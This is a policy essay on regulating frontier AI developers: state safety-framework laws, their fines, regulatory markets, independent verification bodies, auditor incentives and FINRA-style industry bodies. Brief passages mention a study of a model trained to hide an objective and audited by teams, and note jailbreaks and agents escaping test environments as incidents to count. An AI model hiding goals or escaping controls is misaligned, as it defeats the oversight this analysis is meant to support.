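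But the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It must first obtain an order, and can then seek penalties if the company violates it, as it did with Facebook. States have similar laws, and many let their attorneys general seek fines immediately. In either case, the government has to show that the promise mattered to customers, which is easier for a promise about their data than for one about a filter that protects strangers from a pathogen. Enforcement also depends on officials' priorities. Crowell & Moring lists the FTC's chairman among the leaders of the new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates policy for a White House that has endorsed self-policing.

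Securities law lets investors sue a company that sold them shares using a prospectus with a materially false statement about safety, without proving that it meant to deceive them. For most later statements, they must show that the company lied or was reckless. In 2022, Boeing paid $200 million to settle Securities and Exchange Commission charges that it had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX. It neither admitted nor denied the charges.

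Securities law gives Anthropic, which filed its prospectus in October, a strong reason to describe its safety practices accurately. It gives the company less reason to improve them, because a frank warning that safeguards may fail also protects it from lawsuits. Courts often dismiss claims based on general statements, such as a commitment to safety, because no reasonable investor would rely on them. Any compensation goes to people who lost money on the shares, not to people the model harmed.

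Those people would usually have to sue for negligence. Industry practice is then evidence of reasonable care, but it isn't conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off the New Jersey coast after missing the weather warnings because they had no working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held the owner liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. AI developers therefore can't be sure of escaping liability by lowering their standards together.

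A developer's own framework can also be evidence, since it shows that the company knew of a danger and a way to reduce it. Courts don't usually treat breaking an internal policy as negligence in itself, partly because that would punish companies for setting themselves high standards. The victim must also show that the failure caused the harm. If terrorists used several models and a library to make a pathogen, a victim might never be able to prove that one missing filter caused the harm. Above all, a negligence suit normally begins after someone has been hurt.

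### What three states require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws, in largely the same words, that require large frontier AI developers to write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. The main duties apply to a developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The framework must cover ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside testing, the security of model weights and the risks of using models internally. The developer chooses the thresholds and safeguards itself.

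With each new frontier model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and of how far outsiders were involved. All three states ban materially false statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, but excuse those made reasonably and in good faith.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company writes | A framework describing how it "approaches" the ten subjects | A framework describing "in detail" how it "handles" them | A framework describing how it "approaches" them |
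| What the state can check | Published reports, confidential summaries of internal risks, and incident reports within 15 days | The same kinds of documents, with incident reports within 72 hours | The same, with incident reports within 72 hours, plus a redacted annual audit |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | A separate maximum for repeat violations |
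| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, but January 1, 2028 for the framework and audit |

California's law was the first in the country, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives officials no power to test a model or inspect a developer's offices, so they depend heavily on documents and insiders. The law protects employees who report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general, but only if their job is to deal with the risk of critical incidents. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

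SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. If a Pentagon contract required a developer to break its own framework, California might be unable to fine the developer.

Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. They lowered the maximum fine from $10 million, added the good-faith exception and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. An earlier version would have required annual outside audits starting in 2030, which would have given the small audit industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*. The final law only requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors.

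New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a set of amendments the following March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Legislature's *A. 9449* creates an office in the state's financial regulator to administer the law and makes large developers pay for it. That could give the state some of the permanent expertise that California's law doesn't provide. A large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a statement identifying the company, its main owners and its contacts. This is closer to registration than a license, because the developer doesn't have to show that its model is safe.

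Illinois requires annual independent audits, which neither of the other two states does, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer may have no financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act, and must report any material departure from the Act's requirements, which include following the developer's own framework.

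Within 30 days, the developer has to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit. State officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may black out trade secrets and security details. The auditor may therefore know much more than the state officials who decide whether to sue.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws amount to a national standard, since developers will offer the same models in every state. But none of the three states has the power to send back a weak framework, which is an important part of Braithwaite's plan.

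### A developer that breaks its framework

A hypothetical developer promises in its published framework that outside testers will finish trying to defeat its biology filters before it releases any model. On March 1, 2027, it releases a model with three weeks of that testing left. Waiting would have cost it $300 million in profit, or $100 million a week.

The developer must publish a report on the model by the day of release. If the developer admits in the report that the tests were unfinished, anyone can compare it with the framework and see the violation. If the developer claims that the tests were finished, it has also made a false statement, and an employee who knows the truth can tell the attorney general.

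Suppose the developer lies, and both California and New York win their cases. If New York's court counts the false statement as a later violation, the largest fines would be

California: $1 million + $1 million = $2 million

New York: $1 million + $3 million = $4 million

for a total of $6 million, or 2 percent of what the developer gained by not waiting. The fines would have to be more than 50 times as large to make the early release unprofitable, even if the states caught every violation. For a real comparison, Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came to about $90 million a day, so it earned SB 53's maximum fine roughly every 16 minutes. The EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue for developers of general-purpose models.

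An attorney general might argue that every day of release was a separate violation, but the statutes don't define how to count violations. California's unfair-competition law also lets the attorney general ask a court to stop unlawful business practices. It is unclear whether a judge would use that law to take a model offline because its developer broke its own framework.

The fines are therefore too small to matter much by themselves. The state laws probably have more effect through the evidence they create, because proof of a false statement would help investors, customers and any later victims sue for far more than $6 million. American developers face small state fines and possibly a drastic federal order, as in June 2026, with very little in between.

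### A developer that changes its framework first

Now suppose the same developer expects the delay. On February 20, it changes its framework to promise outside testing "where practicable". It releases the model on March 1, as before.

All three statutes allow this. A developer must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days of a material change, in this case by March 22, so the public might not learn of the weaker promise until three weeks after the release. A lawyer could argue that the old framework applied until the developer published the new one, but a careful company would avoid the dispute by publishing the new framework and its justification on February 20.

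The justification only has to be honest. If the developer truthfully wrote that a rival was about to release a similar model, no state could fine it for changing its framework, however weak that reason was. Deception and securities laws would also be of little use, because the developer had withdrawn its promise openly. The old framework might still help a victim in a negligence case, as evidence that the developer knew of a safer practice and had considered it feasible.

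A developer that breaks its promise risks a small fine and a damaging lawsuit, but if it weakens the promise nine days before it would have broken it, it mainly risks bad publicity. All three laws would have allowed Anthropic's late change to its security standard in May 2025, as long as the company published an explanation.

Legislators could close much of this gap by requiring notice before a weaker rule takes effect. With 30 days' notice, the developer in the example would have to wait until March 22, by which time the outside testers would have finished. Changes that strengthened the framework could still take effect at once. Developers and officials would sometimes disagree about whether a change weakened the framework, and a state would need capable staff to decide.

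### Do binding frameworks encourage vague promises?

A law that punishes only broken promises gives companies a reason to promise less. California and Illinois require a developer to describe how it "approaches" outside testing, and even a promise to do it only "where appropriate" meets that requirement.

However, the frameworks were already vague when Stelling and colleagues scored them in 2025, before any of these laws took effect. Fear of the $1 million maximum fine is unlikely to be the main reason for cautious wording. Companies would have more reason to word their frameworks cautiously if legislators raised the fines without changing the required content.

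A dispute in SB 53's first weeks showed how much a framework's wording can matter when the company that wrote it is also the first to interpret it. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model with high cyber capability. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods.

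A developer can also separate its legal duties from its voluntary commitments. In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and described its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy that might go further than the law. One benefit is that a company can try a demanding practice without risking a fine if it fails. But the state may be unable to enforce the promises that attract the most public attention. Still, SB 53 defines a framework broadly enough that a court might count both documents, and its ban on false statements covers claims about either.

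New York's wording should help somewhat. A developer that must describe "in detail" how it handles outside testing would struggle to defend a single sentence saying that it uses such testing where appropriate. The Act also has a section on rulemaking, so officials may be able to specify how much detail they expect.

Illinois's audits are less likely to help. An auditor has to assess whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, and a vague framework is easier to comply with than a precise one. A developer that promised very little could receive a clean report, which customers might mistake for proof that its models were safe. The auditor would need a standard written by someone other than the developer to judge whether the framework itself is adequate.

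## Could private regulators licensed by government do better?

A government that doubts its ability to write such a standard could create a regulatory market, in which it licenses private experts to write the standard and makes them compete for the work.

### How a regulatory market would work

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, give a detailed account of the idea, which they first published in 2019. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, so his own company would be among those under regulation. They want to solve two problems at once. Legislatures find it hard to turn broad goals into technical requirements. Industry standards bodies have the technical skill, but they end up making choices about values that should belong to governments answerable to voters. The system would work like this:

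1. Government sets the outcome it wants. This can be a number, such as how often a bank's AI may approve a fraudulent transaction, or a principle, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents in self-driving cars.
2. Private regulators apply for licenses and have to show that their methods achieve the outcome.
3. Companies must buy regulatory services from a licensed regulator, but can choose which one.
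4. The regulator writes detailed requirements, checks that its clients meet them and penalizes those that don't.
5. Government audits the regulators' results and can revoke the license of one that fails.

The private regulator, rather than the developer, would do all three tasks of governance, and government would regulate the regulator. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to produce better tools, such as software that continually samples a bank's transactions. A private regulator could also pay salaries that a government can't and hold licenses in several countries. Hadfield and Clark don't claim the system would suit every case.

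Dean Ball proposes a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A government body would license private organizations to publish safety standards and certify the developers that met them. A certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing its models, unless the developer had been reckless, grossly negligent or deceitful. The government could revoke the license of an organization that ignored violations.

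A developer would join Ball's system if the protection from liability were worth more than it cost. If it expected to pay $30 million a year in damages for customers' misuse, it would accept fees and safeguards costing up to that much. Victims would lose whatever the developer saved in damages. The incentive to join is also weakest for the worst dangers. As Shavell's work implies, a company gains nothing from protection against the part of a claim that it could never pay. It would also have no reason to buy protection against harms that victims could never trace to its model.

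### California's SB 813

Fathom, a nonprofit, turned Ball's idea into model legislation, according to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. It then sponsored SB 813 in California. The bill began in February 2025 as a measure on occupational therapists' records, and Senator Jerry McNerney rewrote it in March, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. Its legal protection shrank each time legislators returned to it:

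| Version | Who approves the private bodies | What their work does for a developer in court |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | The attorney general | Certification defeats a claim for injury or property damage, unless the misconduct was intentional |
| May 2025 | The attorney general | The court presumes that a certified developer took reasonable care, but the victim can offer evidence that it didn't |
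| Signed September 9, 2026 | The Government Operations Agency | An audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |

The March 2025 version went much further than Ball had proposed, because it protected developers from liability for their own negligence and also protected companies that used a certified product. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could recover nothing from the company or the developer. The committee also worried that the attorney general would have too little control. He would have had to approve at least one private body, could not have changed its plan, and would have relied on the body's own audit of its independence from industry.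 Fathom told the committee that only a handful of organizations had the necessary expertise, and that it was one of them.

The May version, with its weaker presumption, stalled in committee that month. McNerney revived the bill in 2026 without special protection from lawsuits. A June 2026 draft would have created a seven-member state commission to write safety standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about every use of AI, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Legislators also dropped the commission and its standards.

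SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed, requires the agency to publish criteria by January 1, 2028, for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs), the private bodies that will assess AI systems (GovBuddy, 2026). Developers don't have to hire an IVO. Each applicant for designation proposes its own benchmarks and methods. The agency must consider an IVO's expertise and independence, but a developer may pay its IVO directly at market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result.

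California therefore kept the licensing but dropped both the requirement that developers buy from a private regulator, which Hadfield and Clark propose, and the reward for doing so, which Ball proposes. Under SB 813, a developer might still want an audit to reassure customers, to help defend a negligence suit or to satisfy Illinois, which will require one. Those reasons may be enough for a developer that expects to pass.

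The state also no longer sets an outcome, which was the government's main job in Hadfield and Clark's plan. The 2025 versions at least let the attorney general remove a private body if a model it had certified caused significant harm, or if its methods became obsolete. The signed law lists other grounds that the agency must consider, such as conflicts of interest, false statements and poor cybersecurity. An IVO with none of these problems could approve dangerous models without being removed, unless the agency decided that its approvals cast doubt on its competence.

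A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From January 1, 2029, anyone who sells audits of AI systems' compliance with California law must join a public registry, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors may not have financial or business ties that would impair their independence, and the state can remove them from the registry. An earlier version would have made auditors wait 12 months before taking a job with a company they had audited. The official summary of the final law mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit, so an auditor who hopes to work for a developer afterward still has a reason to be lenient.

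As of July 2026, California was preparing to register AI auditors but had not enacted a requirement for independent audits. Registering auditors first makes some sense. Industry groups had opposed compulsory audits partly because the AI auditing profession was "virtually non-existent", and the Assembly committee concluded from this that the state first had to settle who could audit and by what standards. But if legislators never require audits, careless developers can avoid them.

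### Connecticut and Congress

In the spring of 2026, Connecticut enacted a pilot closer to Ball's proposal. Its consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs, and AI Frontiers reports that their certification would help a company in court without shielding it entirely. The pilot could produce useful evidence if the state records which developers join, which IVO each chooses and how often each IVO refuses a certificate. If nearly every developer chose the IVO with the fewest refusals, that would be a warning that they may be seeking the most lenient one.

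The federal FRONTIER Act would bring the United States closest to Hadfield and Clark's version. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on July 23, 2026. The bill would require the largest frontier developers to have licensed IVOs continually assess whether their frameworks adequately reduce catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50. That is a harder test than whether a developer follows the framework it wrote. The Commerce Department could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the bill would override state rules on the same subjects.

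Fathom praises the bill for setting one public standard, letting competing IVOs choose the testing methods, and allowing government to revoke an IVO's license if its work fails in practice. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the June discussion draft that preceded the bill would have required audits every six months, allowed penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, and given CAISI $300 million over three years. That would be about ten times CAISI's current budget. An agency needs that much money to judge whether the IVOs it licenses are competent.

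The bill was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, when Obernolte said he hoped for a hearing in November. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte thought the wider package of AI bills could be ready for a floor vote in December. If Congress doesn't pass the FRONTIER Act before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to start again.

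### Would developers choose the most lenient regulator?

If developers can choose their regulator, they may choose the one least likely to stop them. The Senate Judiciary Committee warned that certifiers competing for clients could start a "race to the bottom", and AI Frontiers makes the same objection to the FRONTIER Act and the Connecticut pilot.

A simple calculation shows why frontier AI is a hard case. Suppose a private regulator has two clients, each paying it $20 million a year, and either would leave if the regulator failed its model. Failing a dangerous model costs the regulator $20 million a year for certain. Passing it puts the license at risk, and with it $40 million a year, but only if government discovers what happened. So the regulator does better by being honest only if

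chance of discovery × $40 million > $20 million

which means the chance must be above one half. With 20 clients it would have $400 million to lose, and a chance above one in 20 would be enough. Frontier AI has only a handful of large developers, so each private regulator would depend heavily on every client.

Credit-rating agencies are the best-known example of such a market. They judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and since the 1970s bond sellers have chosen and paid the agencies that rate their bonds. The US government officially recognizes certain agencies, and for years it required many banks and funds to rely on their ratings. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, set up by Congress to investigate the 2008 crash, reported that 83 percent of the mortgage securities Moody's had given its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

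Conflict of interest was one cause. Another was that the agencies used models based on years of rising house prices, and an honest agency could have made the same mistake. But in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found evidence that competition itself can lower quality. They studied the growth of a third agency, Fitch, in a market that Moody's and Standard & Poor's had dominated. Where Fitch gained more business, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting default. None of the three lost its official status after the crisis, although the threat of losing a license is supposed to keep private regulators honest.

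### The auditors of Gujarat

Better evidence on how to fix the problem comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Under a court order of 1996, many polluting plants there had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe a two-year experiment at 473 plants. They left about half the plants under the old system and randomly selected 233 for a new one, which made four changes:

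- The experimenters assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a common pool instead of a payment from the plant.
- Independent engineers visited a random sample of plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were accurate earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke. The engineers' own measurements showed that 59 percent did. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit. The plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest drop compared with the differences between plants. The dirtiest plants made most of the reduction. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one,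 so the improvement did not come just from hiring better people.

The trial is strong evidence that letting companies choose and pay their own auditors can corrupt audits, and that government can repair much of the damage. It can't show which change mattered most, because the plants got all the changes together. Auditing a chimney is also easier than auditing a frontier model, because a second engineer can repeat the measurement with the same instrument a few weeks later, while AI evaluators have no agreed instrument.

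### How to pay for vigilance

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses game theory to examine how government should reward private regulators. In its model, a regulator first decides whether to invest in good inspection. AI companies see that choice and then decide whether to take safety precautions.

Paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch can backfire. Suppose good inspection costs a regulator 1 and frightens its companies into behaving safely, while bad inspection costs nothing and catches nobody. Even with a bounty of 5, a regulator that inspects well has nobody to catch and loses 1, while one that inspects badly breaks even. Regulators therefore choose bad inspection, and the companies cut corners on safety.

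Bova and colleagues recommend vigilant incentives, under which government pays every regulator except one that missed unsafe behavior it should have found. A payment of 5 makes good inspection more profitable than bad, because the good regulator earns 5 − 1 = 4, while the bad one gets nothing for missing that its companies cut corners.

This works only if government finds out about the misses. If it discovers one in ten, the bad regulator keeps its payment nine times in ten and earns 4.5 on average, more than the good one's 4. The payment would have to exceed 10 for good inspection to earn more. Bova and colleagues therefore want government to keep its own strong monitoring capacity. They find that when the risks are uncertain, regulatory markets under vigilant incentives balance safety against unnecessary delay better than direct government regulation. But their model matches each company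 with a regulator, so it doesn't test the objection that companies would shop for a lenient one.

### What would each remedy fix?

The main proposals for keeping private regulators honest deal with different parts of the problem:

| Remedy | What it would fix | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | A developer could not pick a lenient regulator | The regulator might lack the skill for that model, or its staff might hope for a job with the developer |
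| Pooled fees | The regulator's income would not depend on pleasing a client | A developer that could still choose would look for a sympathetic regulator |
| Checks on auditors | Government could catch careless or dishonest work | Government would need experts who could repeat the tests |
| Mandatory insurance | The assessor would lose money if it underestimated a risk | Insurers could not cover the largest losses |

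Random assignment most directly answers the objection that developers would shop for lenient regulators, but it removes the competition for clients that Hadfield and Clark count on to produce better methods. Government could restore some of that competition by giving more assignments to regulators that did well in its checks. Regulators would then compete to satisfy the government instead of the developers. In 2010, Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission to study a system in which a board would choose the credit rating agency for certain securities, but the commission never adopted one.

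Pooled fees need less change to the market. Anthropic suggested them in its June framework, along with licensing for evaluators, although its later draft bill let developers pay evaluators directly. A fund could charge each large developer according to its revenue and pay evaluators at a fixed rate. The fund alone would help little, because an evaluator that expected to lose its next assignment after a harsh report would still feel pressure to be lenient. Pooled fees work best when combined with random assignment, as in Gujarat.

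AI Frontiers prefers compulsory liability insurance because an insurer loses its own money if it underestimates a risk. Suppose a developer has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $10 billion loss that its policy covers. A fair premium is $100 million a year. An insurer that wanted the business could pretend that the chance was 0.5 percent and charge $50 million, but it would then lose $50 million a year on average. A lenient certifier that understated the risk in the same way would keep its fee. An insurer also has a reason to inspect the developer and charge less for safeguards that work.

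Insurers have long done this for steam boilers. The Hartford Steam Boiler company began combining inspection with insurance in 1866, when boilers exploded often enough for it to learn which precautions helped. But an insurer that underprices a rare disaster may collect premiums for decades before its mistake becomes obvious, and its managers may have taken their bonuses and left by then. The insurer AIG had its own capital at stake when it backed mortgage securities before 2008, but it still misjudged them, and the US government committed up to $182 billion to rescue it. A policy with a $10 billion limit also gives the insurer no reason to care whether a disaster does $20 billion of harm or $2 trillion. Insurance is therefore a promising way to oversee the risk of ordinary accidents and medium-sized cyberattacks, but a poor substitute for a regulator when the danger is a pandemic.

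### Can government tell a good regulator from a bad one?

Even an honest private regulator may be incompetent, and government has to be able to notice. Most of Hadfield and Clark's examples involve frequent events. A bank processes millions of transactions, so within months a government could compare fraud rates at banks under two different regulators and withdraw the worse regulator's license. It can't compare regulators this way on catastrophes, because they are too rare.

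Suppose a good regulator's clients have a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a bad regulator's clients have a 1 percent chance. The chances of ten years without one are

good regulator: 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 99.0 percent

bad regulator: 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90.4 percent.

A good private regulator and a bad one will probably both have records free of catastrophes. If officials began by thinking a regulator equally likely to be good or bad, ten years without a catastrophe should lower their estimate that it is bad only from 50 percent to about 48. They would need roughly 330 such years to conclude that it was 20 times as likely to be good as bad. If a catastrophe did happen, revoking the license would come too late to prevent it.

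This is a serious problem for the FRONTIER Act's standard, adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, because nobody can tell from a regulator's results whether it has been met. Government would have to judge the regulators' methods instead. But the main argument for a regulatory market was that officials could set a goal without understanding the methods. If they must judge the methods, they need many of the experts the market was supposed to make unnecessary.

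As a guide, officials could use smaller events that happen often enough to count, such as successful jailbreaks, thefts of model weights or agents escaping a test environment. But as with aviation's incident reports, a higher count may only mean better reporting, and if high counts hurt regulators in the market, they would have a reason to look less hard.

A more promising method is to plant a flaw and see who finds it. Anthropic's researchers tried this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). They trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed.

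A licensing agency could run such tests every year. Suppose it plants ten flaws and requires each regulator to find at least eight. A good regulator that finds 90 percent of planted flaws on average would pass about 93 percent of the time, while a mediocre one that finds half would pass about 5 percent of the time. The agency would learn far more from one round of tests than from decades without a disaster. The tests would also cost less than testing every developer's models directly, since a few experts could examine all the licensed regulators.

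But government can plant only the flaws its experts have thought of. Private regulators would learn to look for those, much as developers can train a model to pass a published benchmark. The agency would have to keep designing new tests based on incidents developers reported.

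## Could a supervised industry body do better?

Congress could require every frontier developer to join a single self-regulatory organization (SRO) supervised by a government agency, instead of licensing competing private regulators. American stockbrokers have worked under such a system since the 1930s, and most of the 2026 proposals for AI borrow from it.

### How FINRA works

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private, not-for-profit corporation that oversees more than 3,200 firms (Cook, *Advancing FINRA’s Mission with AI*). In testimony to Congress, FINRA (2023) traced its legal basis to the Maloney Act of 1938, in which Congress chose to build on the industry's own organizations instead of leaving all supervision to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

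Brokerage firms have to belong to FINRA, whereas a public company can choose which stock exchange to list on, as Thomas (2026) explains in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. Industry fees pay for FINRA's $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's. Its board has 10 industry governors and 12 public governors, who cannot have a material business relationship with a member firm.

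FINRA drafts its own rules, but the SEC can reject or rewrite them. A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. A major change needs public comment and SEC approval, which often takes a few months.

Suppose inspectors find that a broker traded heavily in a client's account just to earn commissions. FINRA can fine him, make him repay the client, suspend him or bar him from the industry for life. He can contest the charge before a hearing panel, then appeal within FINRA, to the SEC and finally to a federal court. But he can't switch to a more lenient regulator, as an AI developer might if it could choose among competing ones.

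### How a supervisor can order a rule

An industry body can also protect its members by never writing an inconvenient rule. American law deals with this problem more directly for the power grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) began as a voluntary association of utilities. In August 2003, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and two years later Congress made reliability standards mandatory under the supervision of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC).

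FERC can order NERC to propose a standard on a specific subject. After gunmen damaged 17 transformers at a California substation in April 2013, FERC ordered NERC on March 7, 2014, to propose a physical security standard within 90 days. NERC filed one after 77 days, and FERC approved it that November.

However, FERC can't write its own rule when it sends back a weak proposal, and Thomas notes that it can't punish NERC for an inadequate response. The SEC can write the missing rule itself. For AI, he would combine the two approaches by letting the supervising agency request a rule by a deadline and impose its own if the industry's answer was inadequate. This would give developers a reason to write a serious rule, since they would probably like the agency's version less.

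### Four proposals for AI

Thomas proposed an AI version of FINRA in April 2026 and published a fuller design in July. Google proposed its own version in June, which it called a Frontier AI Regulatory Organization. In July, Hassabis described a similar standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a government plan (carried by Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026).

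| | Google | Hassabis | Treasury, as reported | Thomas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Companies that have developed a frontier model | Developers whose models pass benchmark thresholds | Not reported | Developers with a model trained on 10²⁶ operations or more |
| Board | Independent directors and industry, with no stated majority | Mostly independent experts, with industry, government and open-source seats | Not reported | Independent governors, two or three more than industry |
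| Funding | Industry | Mostly industry | Unclear | A charge on companies that supply computing power |
| Supervisor | Possibly Commerce, Treasury or Energy | The federal government | The SEC | An agency built from CAISI, inside Commerce |
| Powers before release | Receives the developer's statement that it followed its own framework | Reviews models for up to 30 days, voluntarily at first | Unclear | Requires models to pass its tests |
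| Foreign models | Reciprocal recognition with other countries | Same review as American models | Not reported | Must comply, but developers get no vote |
| Open-weight models | Not addressed | Same review as closed models | Not reported | The agency clears them and keeps a registry |

The organization Google proposes would have the least power at first, because it would rely on companies' own statements and yearly audits of their procedures. Hassabis, though he runs part of Google, would have the body test models soon after it opened and would let it coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough.

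The Treasury plan was much vaguer. It would have given Wall Street firms, which worry about AI-assisted hacking, a larger role in setting safety standards alongside the AI companies. The SEC knows how to supervise an SRO, but Thomas objects that the agency lacks the technical staff and security clearances to judge cyber or biological threats. He prefers CAISI, although Congress would have to turn it into a full regulator first.

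He also changed his own design. The April version gave each member company a board seat. In July he proposed that members elect a smaller number of industry governors, so that no single company could easily push through rules that favored it.

Open-weight models are hard for any SRO to regulate because their developers may not do business in the United States. Thomas would therefore regulate whoever offers the model to American customers. A company could deploy an open-weight model only if it was registered, and would have to declare, under penalty, that it had not weakened the safeguards. He acknowledges that these controls would work better on businesses than on individuals. They would do little against someone who downloaded a model at home to plan an attack. Kahn (2026) points out in *A FINRA for AI?* that none of the plans would cover a model that a foreign government built for its own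 military.

### One model under Thomas's design

Imagine that a developer has a new model that scores above the SRO's threshold on a test of dangerous biology. The SRO's rules allow the model's filter to miss no more than 2 of 200 disguised requests for help with a pathogen. These numbers are invented, but the procedure follows Thomas's two articles:

1. The developer's safety officer, who might need a license from the SRO, signs off on the company's own evaluations.
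2. The SRO's enforcement staff run further tests, which a separate technical staff designed. The filter misses 9 requests.
3. The developer contests the finding. It argues that eight of the nine answers contained only textbook material, so the filter really missed one.
4. The two sides try to settle. The SRO might accept a release in which only vetted laboratories can ask biology questions.
5. If they can't agree, the SRO holds a formal hearing. The developer can appeal the decision to the SRO's board, then to the supervising agency and then to a federal court.

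If the developer released the model during the dispute, the SRO could order stricter monitoring, while the agency could suspend the model or impose a large fine.

The hardest part of appealing is the wait. Thomas sets no deadlines for the appeals, and a model that must pass before release would presumably stay off the market until they ended. If the hearing and the first two appeals took 17 weeks, and the developer lost $100 million in profit each week, it would lose $1.7 billion before reaching a court. Most developers would settle long before then, even if they were right about the eight answers.

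Congress could reduce that pressure. The Cato Institute suggests that the statute set deadlines for agency review and say whether a developer may release a model with temporary safeguards during an appeal. In this case, the developer could release the model with biology questions blocked. Temporary safeguards would be harder to apply if the dispute were about an agent's tendency to escape its controls, because a company can't remove that tendency by blocking one subject.

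### Does any such body exist?

No AI body of this kind appears to have existed by early December 2026. Hassabis had told Axios in July that he wanted one working "before year-end", and the idea quickly won support. Kahn reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had endorsed it, Altman and Musk had praised it, and even Sacks saw merit in it. By August, though, Sacks was promoting a voluntary body modeled on film ratings, and in September the White House settled for its accord. On December 2, Ramzanali and Lenhart still listed an AI version of FINRA among the ideas people had suggested. According to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, bills in Congress to impose mandatory safety requirements had not become law by late November either.

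Neither the accord nor the Frontier Model Forum is a supervised industry body, because no law requires developers to join and no agency approves the standards. In April, Thomas called the Forum a "proto-SRO" (an early form of self-regulatory organization) and wanted Congress to give it legal powers.

The president could start without Congress. Thomas suggests using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial preparedness, to sponsor a voluntary agreement that would protect developers from antitrust suits. Federal agencies could then limit their AI purchases to companies that met the resulting standards. This might attract developers that want government contracts, but it would not bind the others.

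Kahn quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who understands why Hassabis would begin with voluntary reviews but wants a precise plan for making them compulsory. NERC's history supports him, because utilities followed voluntary reliability rules for decades and Congress made them binding only after a huge blackout. A statute could set a date when AI reviews become compulsory, so the change wouldn't have to wait for a disaster.

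### Would the companies capture it?

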